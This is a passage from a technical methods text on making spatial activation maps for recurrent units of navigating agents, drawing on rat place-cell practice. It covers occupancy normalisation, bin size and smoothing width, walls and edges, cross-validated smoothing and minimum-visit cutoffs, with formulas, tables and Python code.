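Their later paper, on the shortcut maze, has the division. Liu and Borisyuk again use a 30 by 30 grid, this time taking the centre of each grid cell as the grid point, and switch to Gaussian weights:

*w*ₜ,ᵢ = exp(−*d*²(*x*ₜ, *g*ᵢ)/2*σ*²).

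The value at grid point *g*ᵢ, for a unit with activation *h*ₜ at time step *t*, is

Σₜ *h*ₜ *w*ₜ,ᵢ / Σₜ *w*ₜ,ᵢ.

The denominator is a smooth version of *n*(*b*) that counts the time steps near the grid point, giving closer ones more weight. If *h*ₜ is always *c*, then *c* factors out of the numerator's sum, the weights cancel, and the map is *c* everywhere. Exponential weights divided by their own sum would give the same result, so this property doesn't come from the change of kernel.

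| | Water maze (2023) | Shortcut maze (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight at distance *d* | exp(−*d*/20) | exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²) |
| Weighted sum divided by | Total number of time steps | Sum of the weights at that grid point |
| Map of a constant unit | Smoothed visit map | Flat |
| Final adjustment | Subtract the mean | Set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 |

With the water-maze formula, heatmaps could fall into pairs of opposite shape just because some units have a positive average activation and others a negative one. The shortcut-maze formula removes this effect, so the effect can't explain the pairs Liu and Borisyuk found in that maze.

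The later formula still mixes data from the two sides of a wall because *d* is the straight-line distance. A time step 10 units away on the other side of the long wall counts as much as one 10 units away along the corridor. Replacing *d* with the length of the shortest path the agent could walk would prevent this.

Similar formulas appear in the literature on rats, both with and without a denominator. Grieves quotes a formula for spikes that divides the weighted spike count by the weighted time, which is the same idea as the shortcut-maze formula. The same review describes another method as an average of a cell's momentary firing rate, with more weight on moments when the rat was near the point in question, but the printed equation gives only the weighted sum. A missing denominator in a printed formula is therefore weak evidence that the code behind a map also lacks one.

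Anyone with access to the code can quickly check whether it divides by occupancy by replacing every recorded activation with 1 and running the program up to the point where it would subtract a mean or rescale the colours. Every bin the agent visited should then have a value of 1. If the values are instead higher in bins the agent visited more often, the program isn't dividing by occupancy. The check has to come before any rescaling because a correct map of a constant unit has zero variance, and a program that tries to set the variance to 1 will either fail or magnify rounding errors into a pattern.

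### What the division assumes

Dividing by *n*(*b*) assumes that the time steps in a bin are a representative sample of the unit's activity there, which may not be true.

Suppose that in one bin of the shortcut maze a unit's activation is 0.8 on the way to the shortcut and 0.2 on the way to the long entrance. If 30 of the 40 steps recorded there come from trips to the shortcut, the map shows 0.65. If only 10 do, it shows 0.35. In general, with *q*ₖ(*b*) for the share of the steps in bin *b* that come from route *k* and *m*ₖ(*b*) for the unit's mean activation there on that route,

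*m*(*b*) = Σₖ *q*ₖ(*b*) *m*ₖ(*b*).

This expression still depends on the mix of routes, though no longer on occupancy. It also holds if *k* stands for the agent's heading or for whether the shortcut was open.

It is hard to say how large this effect is for a typical unit. Liu and Borisyuk found that the planned route showed up more in the activity of the recurrent layer as a whole than in individual units, so for many units the gap between routes may be much smaller than in this example. They also found that units sensitive to the pink wall contributed more to the separation between routes than other units, even in episodes where the shortcut was open and no pink wall was visible. Those units are most worth mapping separately for each route. The combined map is a fair summary if the separate maps agree, but if they differ, it shows an average that may not match the unit's behaviour on either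 route.

A long stay can also let one episode dominate a bin's mean. Early in training, many of Liu and Borisyuk's water-maze agents got stuck and barely moved from where they started. Suppose one agent spends 150 steps stuck in a bin, facing a wall, while a unit's activation is 0.9. In other episodes, the agent crosses the same bin ten times, taking 2 steps each time, with an activation of 0.1. The mean over all 170 steps is 0.81, so the map shows a strong field that comes almost entirely from one episode.

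One alternative is to average over passes, where a pass is one continuous visit to a bin. The program finds the mean activation within each pass, then averages those means. In this example, the average over 11 passes is 0.17. Grieves makes a similar distinction for rats. The standard method treats all the data in a bin as one uniform sample, whereas a method based on individual passes is probably more sensitive to how consistently a cell fires across visits.

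Both averages are valid. The mean over time steps is the expected activation at a randomly chosen moment in the bin, while the mean over passes is the expected activation on a randomly chosen visit. *A*(*b*)/*n*(*b*) computes the mean over time steps, which is the usual choice. Both are easy to compute because the log contains the episode number and time of every step. A large gap between them suggests that a few long stays determine the bin's time-step mean.

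## Choosing the bin size and the smoothing

Dividing by occupancy corrects for where the agent spent its time, but a bin with three time steps still gives an unreliable mean. Larger bins collect more time steps, and smoothing averages each bin with its neighbours, so both bring more data into each value on the map. Both also reduce noise but blur the map, so it makes sense to choose them together.

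### Why bin size and smoothing width are one decision

Halving the side of a bin cuts its area to a quarter, and on average cuts its number of samples to a quarter too. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation of the samples divided by √*n*, so halving the side doubles the error. For example, 43,200 time steps spread evenly over a 300-unit arena give 48 steps per bin with 10-unit bins and 12 with 5-unit bins. If a unit's activation varies within a bin with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the bin's mean rises from 0.043 to 0.087.

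This assumes that the time steps are independent, which they rarely are. If activation hardly changes during a pass through a bin, the error depends more on the number of passes than on the number of steps. Halving the side of a bin roughly halves the number of paths that cross it, so the error grows by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2.

Smoothing can remove the extra noise that comes with smaller bins. A Gaussian with smoothing width *σ* reduces noise about as much as averaging all the samples in an area of 4π*σ*². With *σ* at 10 units, that area holds about 600 of the 43,200 steps, so the error falls to about 0.012 whether the bins are 5 or 10 units wide.

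Bins also blur the map, because every position in a bin gets the same value. For bins of side *s*, the combined blur has a standard deviation of about

√(*s*²/12 + *σ*²).

With *σ* at 10 units, 10-unit bins raise the blur from 10 to 10.4 units, 20-unit bins raise it to 11.5, and 40-unit bins raise it to 15.3. Once the bins are no wider than *σ*, making them smaller changes little except the computing time.

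The smoothing width needs a unit of distance, because a width given in bins depends on the bin size. *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population* (Tanni, de Cothi and Barry, 2022) and *Rhythmic coordination and ensemble dynamics in the hippocampal-prefrontal network* both smoothed rat data with a standard deviation of 2 bins. The first used 4-centimetre bins and the second used 2-centimetre bins, so the standard deviations were 8 and 4 centimetres.

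Too much smoothing is as harmful as too little, but harder to see. Suppose a unit has a Gaussian field with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 bins. If the agent covers the floor evenly, smoothing with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation is *σ* bins lowers the peak to 9/(9 + *σ*²).

| Smoothing width (bins) | Average height at the peak | Noise at the peak | Typical error at the peak |
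| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The last map would look the cleanest of the four, but its error at the peak is as large as with no smoothing.

Smoothing can also merge fields. Two equal Gaussian fields show separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Fields with a standard deviation of 2 bins and centres 5 bins apart therefore show two peaks. Smoothing them with a Gaussian that also has a standard deviation of 2 bins increases each field's standard deviation to 2.8 bins, and the map then shows a single peak. When Tanni and colleagues counted fields, neighbouring fields often merged at the usual threshold of 1 spike per second, and smoothing made this worse. They therefore raised the threshold in steps of 0.05 to see whether a region split.

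### Grieves' test on simulated rats

The correct map is unknown for real recordings, so Grieves simulated cells with known firing patterns and measured how closely different methods recovered those patterns.

The simulated rats explored a 1.2-metre square. Three groups of 256 place cells had average field radii of 126, 179 and 253 millimetres, with the radius defined as two standard deviations of the field. Many cells had more than one field. Each cell fired at random, with a probability that depended on the rat's position, and also fired a little outside its fields. Grieves generated eight different 64-minute walks and cut them to 4 and 16 minutes to see how the amount of data mattered.

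The study compared six mapping methods over a wide range of settings, with bins from 1 to 640 millimetres for most of them.

| Method | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothed histogram | Bins the spikes and the time, smooths both, then divides | Very fast, and among the most accurate with small bins |
| Averaged shifted histogram | Averages several histograms whose bin edges are slightly offset | Very fast, with moderate accuracy and fine resolution |
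| Adaptive smoothing and adaptive binning (two methods) | Widen the averaging area where data are sparse | Accurate over a wide range of settings, but slower |
| Kernel method | Weights every sample by its distance from each grid point | Among the most accurate, but very slow |
| Temporal kernel method | Estimates the firing rate at each moment, then averages it by distance | Slow, with the largest errors |

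Grieves scored the maps by mean integrated squared error. This meant scaling each map and the true pattern to a total of 1, summing the squared differences between them over every point, and averaging the sums over cells. Because of the scaling, the error reflects the map's shape but not its overall height.

Tiny bins with little smoothing gave speckled maps, and very large bins or heavy smoothing wiped out the fields. A broad range of settings between these extremes worked well, and this range generally grew as recordings got longer. Unsmoothed histograms did best with bins of about 80 millimetres. The blur formula helps explain this, because an 80-millimetre bin blurs the map about as much as a Gaussian with a width of 23 millimetres, which is not far from the best smoothing widths.

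According to the paper's text, smoothed histograms were more accurate than unsmoothed ones. But the printed figures for the lowest average error are 3.1 × 10⁻¹² with smoothing and 1.0 × 10⁻¹² without, which would mean the opposite. At least one of these figures is probably a misprint, since the rest of the paper is consistent with the text.

Grieves then fitted equations to the best settings. With the field radius *r* in millimetres and the recording duration *d* in minutes, the most accurate smoothed histogram has the smallest available bins and a smoothing width of

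16.232 + 0.119*r* − 0.218*d* millimetres.

A second pair of equations balances accuracy against computing time:

- bin size = 22.229 + 0.115*r* − 0.413*d*
- smoothing width = 9.900 + 0.278*r* − 0.617*d*

For the simulated fields and durations, these equations give the following values in millimetres.

| Field radius | Duration (minutes) | Most accurate: smoothing width | Balanced: bin size | Balanced: smoothing width |
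| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 126 | 4 | 30 | 35 | 42 |
| 126 | 16 | 28 | 30 | 35 |
| 126 | 64 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 179 | 4 | 37 | 41 | 57 |
| 179 | 16 | 34 | 36 | 50 |
| 179 | 64 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| 253 | 4 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| 253 | 16 | 43 | 45 | 70 |
| 253 | 64 | 32 | 25 | 41 |

Larger fields and shorter recordings need more smoothing. The equations are straight-line fits, so they fail outside the range of the simulations. For example, with a radius of 179 millimetres, the balanced smoothing width is negative for recordings longer than about 97 minutes. If an experiment has sessions of different lengths, Grieves suggests choosing the settings for the shortest, because they also work reasonably well for the longer ones.

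The equations require a field size, but measuring one requires a map. Grieves proposes using sizes from earlier experiments or estimating the size from how tightly the spikes cluster. An agent's activations have no spikes, so its field size has to be estimated from a rough first map.

Overall, the results favour smoothed histograms. The adaptive and kernel methods were more accurate with balanced settings, but with the most accurate settings the histogram did about as well as the kernel method in a fraction of the time. The kernel method was so slow that Grieves could not test it on recordings longer than 24 minutes. Speed matters if an analysis needs thousands of maps, as it does with several hundred units and dozens of checkpoints.

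Grieves also surveyed more than 100 published settings for the histogram method. Those that used Gaussian smoothing clustered around the balanced solution, which suggests that researchers had been choosing fairly well by eye, but they still varied widely. *Integration of rate and phase codes by hippocampal cell-assemblies supports flexible encoding* describes an earlier method with 2-centimetre bins and a smoothing width of 10 centimetres. *Specific hippocampal representations are linked to generalized cortical representations in memory* uses the same bin size but a smoothing width of 2 centimetres. The first kernel averages over about 25 times the area of the second, so field sizes from the two methods aren't comparable.

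### What carries over to agents

The general trade-off applies to any average over positions, and so does the advice to use small bins and do most of the averaging through smoothing. The most accurate smoothing width in the 16-minute simulations, about a fifth of the field radius, can also serve as a first guess. For a field with a radius of 50 units in Liu and Borisyuk's 300-unit arena, that is 10 units, or one bin of their 30 by 30 grid.

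The equations themselves don't transfer to agents, because minutes of rat data have no fixed equivalent in time steps. The simulated tracker sampled the rat's position 50 times per second, so a 16-minute session contains 48,000 positions. But a cell that fires once per second produces only 960 spikes in that time, and the randomness of those spikes is the main source of noise. A network unit, in contrast, has an activation at every time step. If the network is frozen and has no internal randomness, this activation varies within a bin only because the agent's exact position, heading, surroundings or history differ.

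The noise is also distributed differently across the map. The simulated spikes follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the map is least noisy where the cell is nearly silent. A unit's activation can vary as much outside its field as inside it. When it does, false peaks are as likely far from the field as near it.

In one additional test, Grieves raised and lowered the firing probability by up to 80% over time, to imitate how real place cells vary more from one pass to the next than Poisson firing predicts. This made the best smoothing widths significantly larger. An agent's activations could have a similar effect if they depend on the route, since all the steps in one pass would then be high or low together. More smoothing would reduce the resulting noise, but it can't correct a bin that the agent enters by only one route.

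Coverage also differs, because the simulated rat tended to go where it hadn't been recently, whereas a trained agent goes to its goal. In another test, Grieves biased the walks towards a single location or towards the walls. The best settings stayed the same, but the error rose significantly when the bias was towards a location. You therefore couldn't tell from the equations that maps from goal-directed runs are less accurate.

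The error measure needs replacing too. Scaling a map to a total of 1 makes no sense if its values can be negative, because the total may be zero. The squared difference between predicted and observed activation works for any unit.

An experimenter with a simulator can often record more data instead of smoothing more. Four times as many independent samples halve the noise without blurring the map. This works poorly if the agent follows the same route every time, because most of the new samples land in bins that already have plenty.

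### Smoothing before or after dividing

Let *K*(*b*, *b*′) be the weight that the smoothing gives to bin *b*′ when it computes the value for bin *b*. As before, *A* is a bin's total activation, *n* its occupancy and *m* = *A*/*n* its mean. Smoothing first means smoothing both totals and then dividing:

*m*₁(*b*) = Σ *K*(*b*, *b*′) *A*(*b*′) / Σ *K*(*b*, *b*′) *n*(*b*′).

Dividing first means smoothing the finished means, using visited bins only:

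*m*₂(*b*) = Σ *K*(*b*, *b*′) *m*(*b*′) / Σ *K*(*b*, *b*′), with both sums over bins where *n*(*b*′) > 0.

Since *A* = *n* × *m*, the first formula weights each neighbour by its distance and its occupancy, while the second weights it by distance alone. If occupancy is the same everywhere, *n* cancels and the two maps are identical. *From grid cells to place cells with realistic field sizes* divides before smoothing, but its simulation has uniform occupancy, so the order makes no difference there.

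The maps can be very different when occupancy is uneven. For example, a unit might have mean activations of 0, 1 and 0 in the three bins of a corridor with nothing beyond its ends. The smoothing gives a weight of 1/2 to the bin itself and 1/4 to each neighbour.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean before smoothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Occupancy 100, 2, 100:** smooth first | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
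| Divide first | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| **Occupancy 2, 100, 2:** smooth first | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Divide first | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

In the first case, the agent spent only 2 steps in the middle bin. Smoothing first gives (1/2 × 2) / (1/4 × 100 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 100) = 1/51, or 0.02, so if the unit really has a field there, the map no longer shows it. Dividing first gives 0.50, which would preserve a real field but also a chance response.

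In the second case, the agent spends most of its time in the middle bin. Smoothing first gives each end bin a value of (1/4 × 100) / (1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 100) = 25/26, or 0.96, so a one-bin field spreads over the whole corridor, including the two bins where the unit was silent. Dividing first gives 0.33 in the end bins, which is the ordinary blur from smoothing.

The argument for smoothing first is that it counts every time step equally, so a mean based on 2 steps can't outweigh one based on 100. If activation varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the steps are independent, the noise in the middle bin in the first case would be about 0.035 with smoothing first and 0.18 with division first. Smoothing first would be the clear choice if the three bins had the same true mean activation.

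The argument for dividing by occupancy before smoothing is that neighbouring bins may have different means. When they do, smoothing first pulls the map towards the values in the busiest bins. If an agent has a habitual route, activations on the route spread into places it seldom visits. A narrow field on the route then looks wider than it is, and a field just beside the route may disappear.

Published methods differ in whether they smooth before or after dividing by occupancy. Tanni and colleagues smooth first, as do most rat laboratories, and Liu and Borisyuk's formula for the shortcut maze amounts to smoothing first. Kamiki, Boehringer and colleagues (2018), in *Inducible Knockout of the Cyclin-Dependent Kinase 5 Activator p35*, divide first and leave unvisited bins out of the smoothing. *Rhythmic coordination* also divides first.

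Grieves compared the two orders and found them about equally accurate, except that smoothing first was less accurate with small bins. The simulated rats in that comparison explored fairly evenly, so the result may not hold for an agent that keeps to one route.

A few lines of code compute both maps from the previous section's arrays. Here `sigma` is the smoothing width in bins.

```python
from scipy.ndimage import gaussian_filter

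def blur(z):
    return gaussian_filter(z.astype(float), sigma, mode="constant")

A2, n2 = A.reshape(K, K), n.reshape(K, K)
seen = n2 > 0
smooth_first = blur(A2) / blur(n2)
divide_first = blur(np.where(seen, heatmap, 0)) / blur(seen)
```

Both maps also contain values for unvisited bins near visited ones, so those bins need to be blanked afterwards. If a field appears in only one of the two maps, its appearance depends on the uneven occupancy, and the raw means and visit counts around it are worth checking. Smoothing first is a reasonable default when coverage is fairly even. When coverage is uneven, dividing first is safer, provided that bins with very few visits are excluded before smoothing.

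### How smoothing turns noise into fields

An unsmoothed map of pure noise looks like static, and few people would mistake it for a place field. Smoothing turns the noise into rounded patches that look much more like place fields.

If the noise in each bin is independent and equally strong, smoothing with a width of *σ* bins divides its standard deviation by about 2*σ*√π. At *σ* = 2, that is a factor of 7. The smoothing also makes nearby bins similar. The correlation between two bins a distance *d* apart becomes

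exp(−*d*²/4*σ*²).

With Gaussian smoothing of *σ* = 2 bins, the correlation between the noise in two bins is 0.78 when they are 2 bins apart, 0.37 at 4 and 0.11 at 6. After this smoothing, a 30 by 30 map with 900 bins contains only about as much independent information as 900/(4π*σ*²), or 18, separate patches.

A typical high patch in such a map is 6 to 7 bins wide at half its height. It covers about 35 bins, or 4% of the floor, the same share as the smallest rat place fields that O'Keefe quotes. A reader therefore can't tell from its size or shape that it is noise.

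The height of a patch distinguishes smoothed noise from a strong place field, if the map shows height. Suppose a unit's activity doesn't depend on position, and its bin means scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Smoothing with a width of 2 bins reduces the standard deviation to 0.014, so the highest patch on the map will typically reach about 0.54 and the lowest about 0.46. This map would look almost uniform on a colour scale shared with a unit whose strong field makes its map range from 0 to 1.

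Many published maps don't share a colour scale. Lin and colleagues use min-max scaling, which gives each map's lowest value the bottom colour and its highest value the top colour. A map that ranges from 0.46 to 0.54 then looks as vivid as one that ranges from 0 to 1. This does little harm for their model circuit, where units are silent over much of the maze and the bottom colour usually means zero. It matters more for the conventional recurrent network they compare it with. The maps of its units look diffuse, but the colours can't show whether activation varies a lot across the maze or hardly at all.

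Scaling each map to a variance of 1, as Liu and Borisyuk do, has the same drawback. It would multiply the variation in the noise map by about 70, but the variation in a map with a standard deviation of 0.3 by only about 3.

Tanni and colleagues scale their colours from zero to each cell's peak rate and print that rate above the map. On that scale, the noise map from the example would run from 86% to 100% of the range and look nearly flat. A scale that starts at zero doesn't work for units with negative activations. The simplest alternative is one scale, centred on zero, for all units in a layer. If some fields are then too faint to see, one can scale each map separately and print its minimum and maximum beside it.

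The calculation above is optimistic for an agent, because the noise in neighbouring bins is usually correlated even before smoothing. If activation is high throughout one episode by chance, it raises every bin along that episode's path. Smoothing then reduces the noise by less than a factor of 7, and the false patches are larger and often stretched along the route. Measuring how strong these patches are in a particular recording requires shuffled data.

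### Walls

A Gaussian kernel smooths across walls. Suppose a long wall runs between two rows of bins, and a unit has an activation of 1 everywhere above the wall and 0 everywhere below. With a smoothing width of 2 bins and even occupancy, the first three rows below the wall have smoothed values of 0.40, 0.22 and 0.10.

If the agent spends ten times as long in each bin above the wall as in each bin below it, smoothing before dividing raises the value in the first row below the wall from 0.40 to 0.87. The map shows a strong field where the unit was never active. Dividing before smoothing keeps the value at 0.40, which is still wrong. Placing the bin edges on the wall separates the two sides during binning, but smoothing mixes them again.

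Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, had the same problem when they simulated what an animal senses at each location. Gaussian smoothing blended the signals on the two sides of a wall, so they replaced it with repeated local averaging that stops at walls. The same method works for activation maps:

1. Mark every bin as floor or wall.
2. Replace the value in each floor bin with the average over the floor bins in the 3 by 3 block around it.
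3. Repeat step 2 about 1.5*σ*² times, where *σ* is the desired smoothing width in bins.

The number of averaging steps, *k*, follows from the variance of one step. Averaging over positions −1, 0 and 1 gives a variance of 2/3 in each direction, so *k* steps give 2*k*/3. Setting this equal to *σ*², where *σ* is the smoothing width in bins, gives *k* = 1.5*σ*². A smoothing width of 2 bins therefore takes 6 steps.

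Smoothing first means applying the procedure to *A* and *n* separately and then dividing. On open floor, the result is close to ordinary Gaussian smoothing. In a hairpin maze, one of the environments that Wang and colleagues simulated, values spread along a corridor but not into the next one.

The method works only if walls occupy their own bins. If a wall lies on the line between two rows, as the long wall in the shortcut maze does with 10-unit bins, the 3 by 3 block includes bins on both sides of it. The program then needs a list of the neighbouring bins separated by a wall, so that it can leave them out of each other's averages.

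Grieves mentions similar approaches, such as smoothing only along alleyways or measuring distance along walkable paths, but did not test them. Most experimenters avoid the problem by mapping the maze onto one dimension.

### The edges of the map

Bins at the edge of the environment have neighbours on only one side, and smoothing programs commonly fill in the missing ones with zeros. This does no harm if you smooth before dividing, because the zeros reduce the smoothed activation and occupancy by the same proportion. The formula for dividing first also corrects for the zeros.

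If you smooth a finished map with zeros around it and don't correct the weights, the map shows a unit with constant activation at about half its true value along a wall and a quarter in a corner. The water-maze formula produces the same false pattern. Replacing every activation with 1 reveals this mistake too.

Even with a correct formula, smoothing distorts values at an edge and weakens fields that peak against a wall, because the average there can only draw on bins further inside. Suppose a unit's activation climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the last 5 bins before a wall. With a smoothing width of 2 bins, the map shows about 0.68 at the wall. Smoothing would leave the same climb unchanged in the middle of the floor, because lower values on one side would balance higher values on the other.

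Edges are also noisier, because the smoothing averages over fewer bins there. With even occupancy, the noise is about 1.4 times as strong at a wall as in the middle, and twice as strong in a corner. The highest patch in a map of pure noise is therefore more likely to be in a corner, where people often expect to find place fields, than in an equal area elsewhere.

### Choosing the width by held-out prediction

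A map predicts the unit's activation at each position, so one can choose the smoothing width that gives the best predictions. These must be tested on data that were not used to build the map. Otherwise, the unsmoothed map always scores best, because each bin's mean is the best single prediction for the steps it was computed from.

1. Divide the episodes at random into five groups.
2. Leave out one group and build a map from the other four for each candidate width, such as 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 units.
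3. For every time step in the group left out, take the map's value at the agent's position as the prediction, and square its difference from the actual activation.
4. Repeat until each group has been left out once, then average the squared errors for each width.
5. Choose the width with the smallest average, and build the final map from all the episodes.

Leaving out whole episodes is important because neighbouring time steps are so alike that picking steps at random would make narrow widths look better than they are. Tanni and colleagues took a similar precaution when they estimated a rat's position from its place cells. For each moment, they used maps built without a three-minute window of the recording.

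Some smoothing widths leave bins empty that others fill, so the comparison should include only time steps for which every width gives a prediction. It also helps to include a candidate map with the unit's overall mean in every bin. If no smoothing width predicts better than this map, the recording provides no evidence that position helps to predict the unit's activation.

Averaging the error over time steps gives the most weight to the places where the agent spent the most time. A busy route may have enough data to need very little smoothing, while the rest of the floor needs more. Averaging within each bin and then across bins gives every place equal weight. If the two averages are lowest at very different smoothing widths, no single width suits the whole map, and an adaptive method may do better.

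The best smoothing width will usually differ between units, but maps meant for comparison need a common one because smoothing widens fields. A field with a standard deviation of 20 appears to have a standard deviation of 22 after smoothing with a width of 10, and 36 with a width of 30. To choose a common width, one can divide each unit's squared error by the variance of its activation, so that units with large activations don't dominate, then average over all units.

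## Minimum-visit cutoffs and empty bins

Smoothing can't give a reliable estimate for a bin that the agent crossed only once, far from any other data. The last of the four operations leaves such bins blank. The experimenter must choose the minimum number of visits and how the program should handle the blank bins.

### Why rarely visited bins produce false peaks

The standard error of a bin's mean activation is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the unit's activation and *n* is the number of independent samples in the bin. If *s* is 1, the standard error is 1 with one sample and 0.1 with 100.

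Suppose this unit has a mean of 0 and doesn't respond to position. On a 30 by 30 map, 890 bins have 100 samples each and the other 10 have one each. If activations are normally distributed, the highest value among the 890 well-sampled bins is typically about 0.3, and the highest among the 10 single-sample bins is about 1.5. The map's peak falls in a single-sample bin about 99 times in 100, although those bins make up only about 1% of the floor.

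A false peak also makes real fields elsewhere on the map harder to see. With min-max scaling, the colour scale would run from about −1.5 to 1.5, so a real field with a height of 0.5 would look only slightly brighter than its surroundings.

### Counting passes instead of time steps

The formula *s*/√*n* overstates the evidence when consecutive samples resemble each other, as an agent's usually do. Let *ρ* be the correlation between one time step and the next, and assume that it falls to *ρ*² over two steps, *ρ*³ over three and so on. Then *n* consecutive steps are worth about

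*n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.9, 100 consecutive steps are worth about 5, and the error is 0.44 instead of 0.1.

This approximation only works for long stretches. For a 5-step pass it gives 0.26 independent steps, which can't be right because a single step counts as 1. The exact calculation gives 1.2. Twenty separate 5-step passes therefore count as about 23 independent steps, if the passes are independent of one another, while one 100-step stay counts as 5 or 6. Occupancy is 100 in both cases, so a cutoff in time steps treats them alike.

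A cutoff in passes is better, but the usual map averages over time steps, which gives long passes more weight than short ones. If pass *j* lasts *l*ⱼ steps, the effective number of passes is

(Σⱼ *l*ⱼ)² / Σⱼ *l*ⱼ².

For the stuck agent in the earlier example, with one pass of 150 steps and ten of 2 steps, that gives 170²/(150² + 10 × 2²), or 1.3. The bin has 170 steps and 11 passes, but its mean is hardly more reliable than the mean from a single pass.

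Even a count of passes can overstate how much independent data a bin has. An agent that jitters across the edge of a bin starts a new pass every time it returns, and a recurrent unit may stay unusually active for a whole episode. Requiring passes from a minimum number of different episodes guards against both problems.

*Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) divided a simulated robot's maze into 110 bins and averaged the activity of each of 50 recurrent neurons within each bin, separately for each trial. It then averaged the results over 15 trials, so each trial counts once in a bin's mean, however long the robot stayed there. If the robot entered a bin on all 15 trials, the standard error of that mean is about a quarter of the standard deviation between trials.

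With this method, each bin's mean has to leave out the trials in which the robot never entered that bin. Counting those trials as zeros would give a neuron a mean of 0.2 instead of 1 in a bin that the robot entered on 3 of 15 trials, if its activation there was 1 each time.

### Setting the cutoff from a tolerated error

Let *s* now be the standard deviation of the pass means within a bin. To keep the error below *e*, a bin needs *s*²/*e*² effective passes. With *s* = 0.3, the requirement grows quickly:

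| Tolerated error | Effective passes needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 36 |

The tolerable error depends on the height of the fields you want to detect. With a standard error of 0.1, a field 0.3 above its surroundings stands out by three standard errors. That alone does not show that the field is significant, because on a map with 900 bins, about one bin will be that high by chance.

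The following code computes both quantities from the earlier arrays and the logged episode numbers.

```python
start = np.r_[True, (b[1:] != b[:-1]) | (episode[1:] != episode[:-1])]
which = np.cumsum(start) - 1              # pass number of each time step
length = np.bincount(which)               # steps in each pass
pass_bin = b[start]
passes = np.bincount(pass_bin, minlength=K * K)

sq = np.bincount(pass_bin, weights=length**2, minlength=K * K)
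effective = np.divide(n**2, sq, out=np.zeros(K * K), where=sq > 0)

pass_mean = np.bincount(which, weights=activation) / length
centre = np.bincount(pass_bin, weights=pass_mean, minlength=K * K)
centre = centre / np.maximum(passes, 1)
s = np.sqrt(np.sum((pass_mean - centre[pass_bin])**2)
            / (len(pass_mean) - np.sum(passes > 0)))

heatmap[(effective < cutoff).reshape(K, K)] = np.nan
```

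Two or three passes give a poor estimate of *s*, so the code pools the variation from all the bins. The pooled estimate differs between units, but it is simpler to choose one cutoff for a whole layer so that every unit's map has the same gaps.

If the program divides before smoothing, it has to apply the cutoff before smoothing as well, or bins with few passes will add noise to their well-sampled neighbours. For example, suppose three neighbouring bins have 20, 20 and 1 passes, and the smoothing weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The smoothed value in the middle bin has an error of 0.28*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the rate on a single pass. Dropping the bin with one pass and rescaling the other two weights reduces the error to 0.17*s*. If the program smooths before dividing, bins with few passes already have little weight, and it can blank them at the end.

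### What a strict cutoff costs

A strict cutoff can also delete real fields. For example, a unit might have a mean activation of 0.8 in one corner and 0.1 everywhere else, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between pass means. If the agent enters the corner three times in 100 episodes, the standard error of the corner's mean is about 0.06. The activation there is then about 12 standard errors above the rest of the floor, but a cutoff of 9 passes, chosen for noisier units, would remove the field.

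A minimum-visit cutoff removes bins systematically, because a trained agent tends to avoid the same places in every episode. If 100 units had fields spread evenly over the water maze and the cutoff blanked the 36% of the floor closest to the walls, about 36 fields would disappear and the rest would all lie nearer the centre. Someone counting fields might conclude that the network represents the centre better. Dividing the number of fields by the area left after the cutoff avoids this mistake.

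Recording more data is often better than lowering the cutoff. *Time Makes Space* (2024) describes a network that receives the sensory experiences of a randomly moving agent. The researchers froze the network and ran a 20-minute test trial 20 times to get enough data at every location. Repeating trials works well for random movement, but an agent that enters a corner in 1% of its episodes would need about 900 episodes to provide 9 passes. Starting some episodes near the corner would provide them in far fewer episodes, but this only works if the starting state of the recurrent layer doesn't distort the result.

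### Cutoffs in animal experiments

Rat laboratories usually set the cutoff in seconds. Saxena, Barde and Deshmukh (2018), in *Inexpensive, scalable camera system for tracking rats in large spaces*, excluded bins where the rat spent less than 0.4 seconds (12 frames of 30-hertz video). They used 4-centimetre bins in a large room and 2-centimetre bins elsewhere. A rat running at 20 centimetres per second needs about two passes through a 4-centimetre bin to accumulate 0.4 seconds, and about four through a 2-centimetre bin, so the same cutoff is stricter when the bins are small.

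*Spike Train to Spatial Field Conversion*, part of the documentation for the Python spatial neuroscience library neurospatial, describes a cutoff of 0.5 seconds as standard and 1 second or more as conservative. However, the library's default is 0, so it applies no cutoff unless the user sets one.

Muessig, Hauser and colleagues (2015), in *A Developmental Switch in Place Cell Accuracy Coincides with Grid Cell Maturation*, applied a rule to whole sessions when comparing place cells in rat pups and adults. They kept a session only if the rat had visited at least 94% of the arena (585 of 625 bins) and had walked more than 45 metres. With 2.5-centimetre bins, 45 metres of walking averages three to four passes per bin. This rule excludes poorly explored sessions, but it doesn't guarantee enough data in any particular bin. It would also reject most recordings of an agent that goes straight to a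 goal.

A very low cutoff can separate places the rat visited from places it didn't, but remove few unreliable bins. *Differences in firing patterns along the dorsal-intermediate hippocampal axis* (Troha, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 0.3-centimetre bins, smoothed before dividing, and treated bins with less than 1 millisecond as unvisited. Each video frame lasted 33 milliseconds. If the cutoff applies to the smoothed times, a single frame adds just under 1 millisecond to the nearest bin, so two frames close together are enough for that bin to pass.

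Like Grieves' equations, these numbers don't transfer to agents. An agent stuck against a wall would also pass any cutoff based on time.

### Missing, zero or filled in

If a bin has no visits, or fewer than the cutoff, the program can mark it as missing, set it to zero, or estimate its value from its neighbours.

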